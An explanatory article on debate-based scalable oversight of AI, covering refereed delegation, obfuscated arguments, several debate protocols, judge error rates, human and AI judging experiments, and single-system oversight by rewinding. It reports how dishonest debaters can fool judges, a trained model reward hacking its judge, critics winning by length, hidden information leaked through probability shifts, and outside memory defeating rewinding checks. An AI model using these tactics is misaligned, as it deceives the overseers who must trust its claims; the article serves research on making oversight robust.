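Cryptographers had already studied the same idea for cloud computing. *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a client with limited computing power that sends a calculation to two or more servers. In this setup, called *refereed delegation*, the client gets the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest.

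The client can do this by comparing two servers at a time. When they disagree, it runs a dispute like the one about the expenses and drops the loser. An honest server never loses, so even if 999 of 1,000 servers are hostile, the client needs at most 999 disputes. A majority vote would need 501 honest servers. Canetti and colleagues also give a protocol that needs only one round of messages for a broad class of calculations. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version, describes a prototype for Windows programs that was practical on real cloud servers.

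The client in these protocols checks exact machine operations, but an AI debate may end in a claim that only a person can judge, such as "this summary is misleading". Theorists therefore model the judge as an *oracle*, a black box whose answers count as correct by definition.

### When the honest side cannot find the flaw

The challenger in the expenses example could redo the whole calculation. In the original theory, this is always possible because both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest claimant can exploit them with an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither side can locate.

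Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example that they credit to Beth Barnes. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. The claimant says the number is prime and argues like this:

1. If the number had factors, one of them would be no larger than its square root, which has 300 digits.
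2. Divide all the candidates up to that size into ten ranges. None of the ranges contains a factor.

The challenger knows that one range contains a factor, but not which one. If it guesses, the claimant divides the chosen range into ten again. The challenger would have to guess right about 300 times in a row, which has a probability of about one in 10³⁰⁰.

A judge could run the fast test in this case, but many questions have no such shortcut. Siding with the claimant whenever the challenger fails to locate an error lets the claimant win with obfuscated arguments, while accepting the challenger's word that there is an error somewhere lets the challenger defeat any honest but complicated argument. The problem also arose in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

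### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. The claimant has to write out the entire argument in steps that a human could judge, so any flaw must appear in one of those steps. For a large change to a computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. The method therefore can't be used when the full argument is too long to write out.

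*Doubly efficient debate* also allows for a judge whose answers vary at random. The claimant states the probability of each result, and the challenger can stop at any step and dispute the figure. The judge then answers that one question repeatedly to show who was closer. The number of repetitions doesn't depend on the length of the argument. With the constants reprinted in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), the formula requires roughly 20 million repetitions, even if errors in the judgments shift the probability of the final answer by no more than their own size. A practical version might need far fewer, since these constants serve mainly to make the proof work.

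*Prover–estimator debate*, first published in 2025, keeps the step-by-step narrowing but changes the challenger's task:

1. The claimant, now called the prover, divides its claim into subclaims.
2. The challenger, now called the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that subclaim until the judge can settle it. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's errors, but only if it named their direction correctly.

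Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator rates each subclaim 90% likely to be true and rates the main claim false, which it can do without finding the false subclaim. The prover then has to find a mistake in these estimates. It will probably pick a true subclaim, for which 90% is only ten points too low, so it gains little.

An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A proof with 100 essential steps has ρ = 100, because even if each step is wrong only 1% of the time, some step could always be wrong. The protocol may therefore reject a correct mathematical proof. One proposed alternative for such claims is proof-checking software.

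A dishonest prover loses on average over many questions, even if its argument is unstable, but it is not guaranteed to lose on each one. The estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's, and the estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The extra computing power grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step, so ten subclaims contribute a factor of about a billion. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

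### The sensitivity-based protocol

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems:

1. The claimant divides its claim into subclaims and says which of them are true.
2. The challenger calculates the argument's *sensitivity*, ρ, which measures how easily false subclaims could overturn the conclusion. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the claimant loses.
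3. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues there.
4. The judge settles the final claim.

Suppose the claim is that most of 99 studies support a drug, and the claimant says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 studies really support the drug, so at least 17 of the 66 subclaims are false. The challenger picks a false one with probability at least 17/66, or about one in four, which makes ρ about 4. If the claimant had said only 50 studies support the drug, one false subclaim could overturn the conclusion, and ρ would be 50.

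The challenger doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. If the debate has *d* levels, one run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 runs are enough to catch the claim 99% of the time. By comparison, a five-level argument in which each claim splits into 99 subclaims has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom.

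The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If a protocol uses human judgment only as a black box, the challenger and the judge together need on the order of ρ^*d* judgments to find a flaw reliably. This is consistent with the logarithmic bound, which assumes a challenger powerful enough to locate the false step without help.

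| Protocol | Debaters' computing power | What the question must allow | What the judge must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Unlimited | An answer within moderate memory | Settle the final claim correctly |
| Doubly efficient debate (2023) | Polynomial for the honest side, even against a far stronger opponent | A full written argument of manageable length | Answer with stable probabilities |
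| Prover–estimator debate (2025) | More for the estimator than for the prover | A stable argument whose subclaims the honest prover can answer | Settle the final claim correctly |
| Logarithmic bound (February 2026) | Unlimited | The same as original debate | Read a few bits without error |
| Sensitivity-based protocol (October 2026) | Enough for the honest claimant to answer its own subclaims | Sensitivity of at most ρ at every level | Settle the final claim correctly in each of many runs |

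### What happens when the judge is wrong

Human judges make mistakes, and small error rates add up. If a verdict requires 20 correct judgments and each is independently wrong 2% of the time, all 20 are right with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so about a third of verdicts fail. Taking the majority answer of three people for each judgment reduces the error per judgment to about 0.12%, and then only 2.3% of verdicts fail.

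Random errors are a particular problem for the sensitivity-based protocol because it needs so many runs. In the example with 4,700 runs, a dishonest claimant can expect only about five deserved defeats. A judge with a 2% error rate would give an honest claimant about 94 undeserved defeats, so the totals for honest and dishonest claimants would be hard to tell apart. A majority vote of five judges would cut the undeserved defeats to about 0.4 but would require some 23,500 judgments.

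Repetition doesn't help if all the judges share the same bias. Debate can make a shared bias more harmful, because the debaters influence which claims the judge sees. If people have a common misconception about one claim in fifty, a random check will select such a claim 2% of the time, but a dishonest debater who knows about the misconception may be able to steer every dispute to one.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily debaters can sway people. Each of 369 participants read one AI debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least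 one of six AI judges, so a manipulation chosen without this filter would probably have less effect.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. If every judge in a group of 101 had a 41% chance of being right, their majority would be right only about 3% of the time. But speaking order may not explain the difference. There were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier. An overseer can guard against an order effect by running each debate in both orders.

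### Human checks as an interactive proof

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) models a person who can make mistakes when checking details of one AI system's argument. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after enough successful ones.

Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time, even allowing for human error, while a true claim passes 98% of the time.

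| Checks required | Chance of accepting a false claim | Chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | at most 3.1% | 90% |
| 10 | at most 0.1% | 82% |
| 20 | at most 0.0001% | 67% |

More checks make the overseer less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. The overseer has to choose a number of checks that keeps both risks acceptable, and sometimes no such number exists.

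The checks also need a known chance of catching a false claim, however the AI system responds. A conference organiser who checks one of 200 scheduling requirements at random may have only a one in 200 chance of spotting a clash, and would then need about 600 such checks to find it with 95% probability.

Several small checks can be more reliable than one large check that takes the same total effort, because each small check is easier to do. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, five randomised checks of a matrix multiplication met both error targets, while redoing the multiplication did not. Zhang and colleagues assumed the difficulty of each task instead of measuring it, and their simulations involved no people.

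### Experiments with human and AI judges

Early experiments gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates about a long text didn't make human judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) let debaters read a text that the judge could not, and found that judges did better with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed the debaters' information advantage, the benefit was much less consistent.

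*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic problems. The stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. With only five pairs, this explanation of when debate helps is still a hypothesis.

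A judge also has to withstand a model that is being trained to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key. The gain in peak accuracy was small, but the critic also kept accuracy from falling as training continued. This stability may matter more than the higher peak, because an overseer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

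Critics can fool the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also left less room for valid criticism.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy produced no improvement. The result suggests that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

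AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Groups of people did best with a weighted vote, which raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group voting and discussion did not significantly improve the accuracy of AI judges. When copies of the same model discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one. In mixed panels, a minority with the wrong answer gave way more often.

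### Honest arguments with a hidden aim

A debater usually has several honest arguments to choose from, so its choice can influence the judge's other opinions even if the honest side always wins and the verdict is correct. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a city's budget adds up. One of them could win with accurate examples that all make the same department look wasteful. The verdict on the budget would be right, but the judge might also form a poor opinion of that department.

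Holland and colleagues study this problem in doubly efficient debate. The claimant's stated probabilities only have to be accurate to within a small tolerance, so it can shift them slightly to convey information about something else. The shift may be too small to matter in any single round, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose that the challenger also look for persistent shifts across several rounds. This reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it, and it gives the judge more work. They show that the rules allow this behaviour, but give no evidence that AI systems already engage in it.

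### Oversight with a single AI system

Debate also depends on one debater being honest, which may be doubtful if both are copies of the same model. Cryptographers have long known how a single untrusted party can prove the result of a huge calculation to a weak checker. But the most powerful of these proofs rely on the inner workings of each step, which are unavailable when a step is a human judgment.

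In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) looked for single-party proofs that work with such black-box judgments. In October, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) developed a more efficient version in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. Both replace the honest opponent with a condition on the question. The calculation must be *robust*, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the judgments change.

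The method of Guan and colleagues works roughly as follows:

1. The AI system prepares a complete record of the calculation, including the answer it claims for every human judgment.
2. The overseer saves the system's state and asks for one entry in the record.
3. The overseer restores the saved state before asking for another entry, so the system can't adapt its answer to earlier questions.
4. The overseer checks that the result follows from the claimed judgments, and compares a random sample of those judgments with real ones.

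If the result is false but follows from the record, more than a fraction ε of the claimed judgments must be wrong. If ε is 5%, a sample of 90 judgments would include a wrong one about 99% of the time. In a test that used an image classifier as the judge instead of a person, the overseer needed a median of about 76 judgments for calculations with up to 67 million.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proposes another alternative to debate, which can also protect confidential information used in the proof.

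Restoring a saved state works only if the AI system has no outside memory where it can store the earlier questions. The method also can't verify a conclusion that depends on one crucial judgment, because such a conclusion isn't robust. Human error can also lead an overseer to reject honest systems. If a person answered 76 questions with a random error rate of 2%, at least one answer would be wrong about 78% of the time, so an overseer who rejected the result after a single mismatch would turn away most honest systems.
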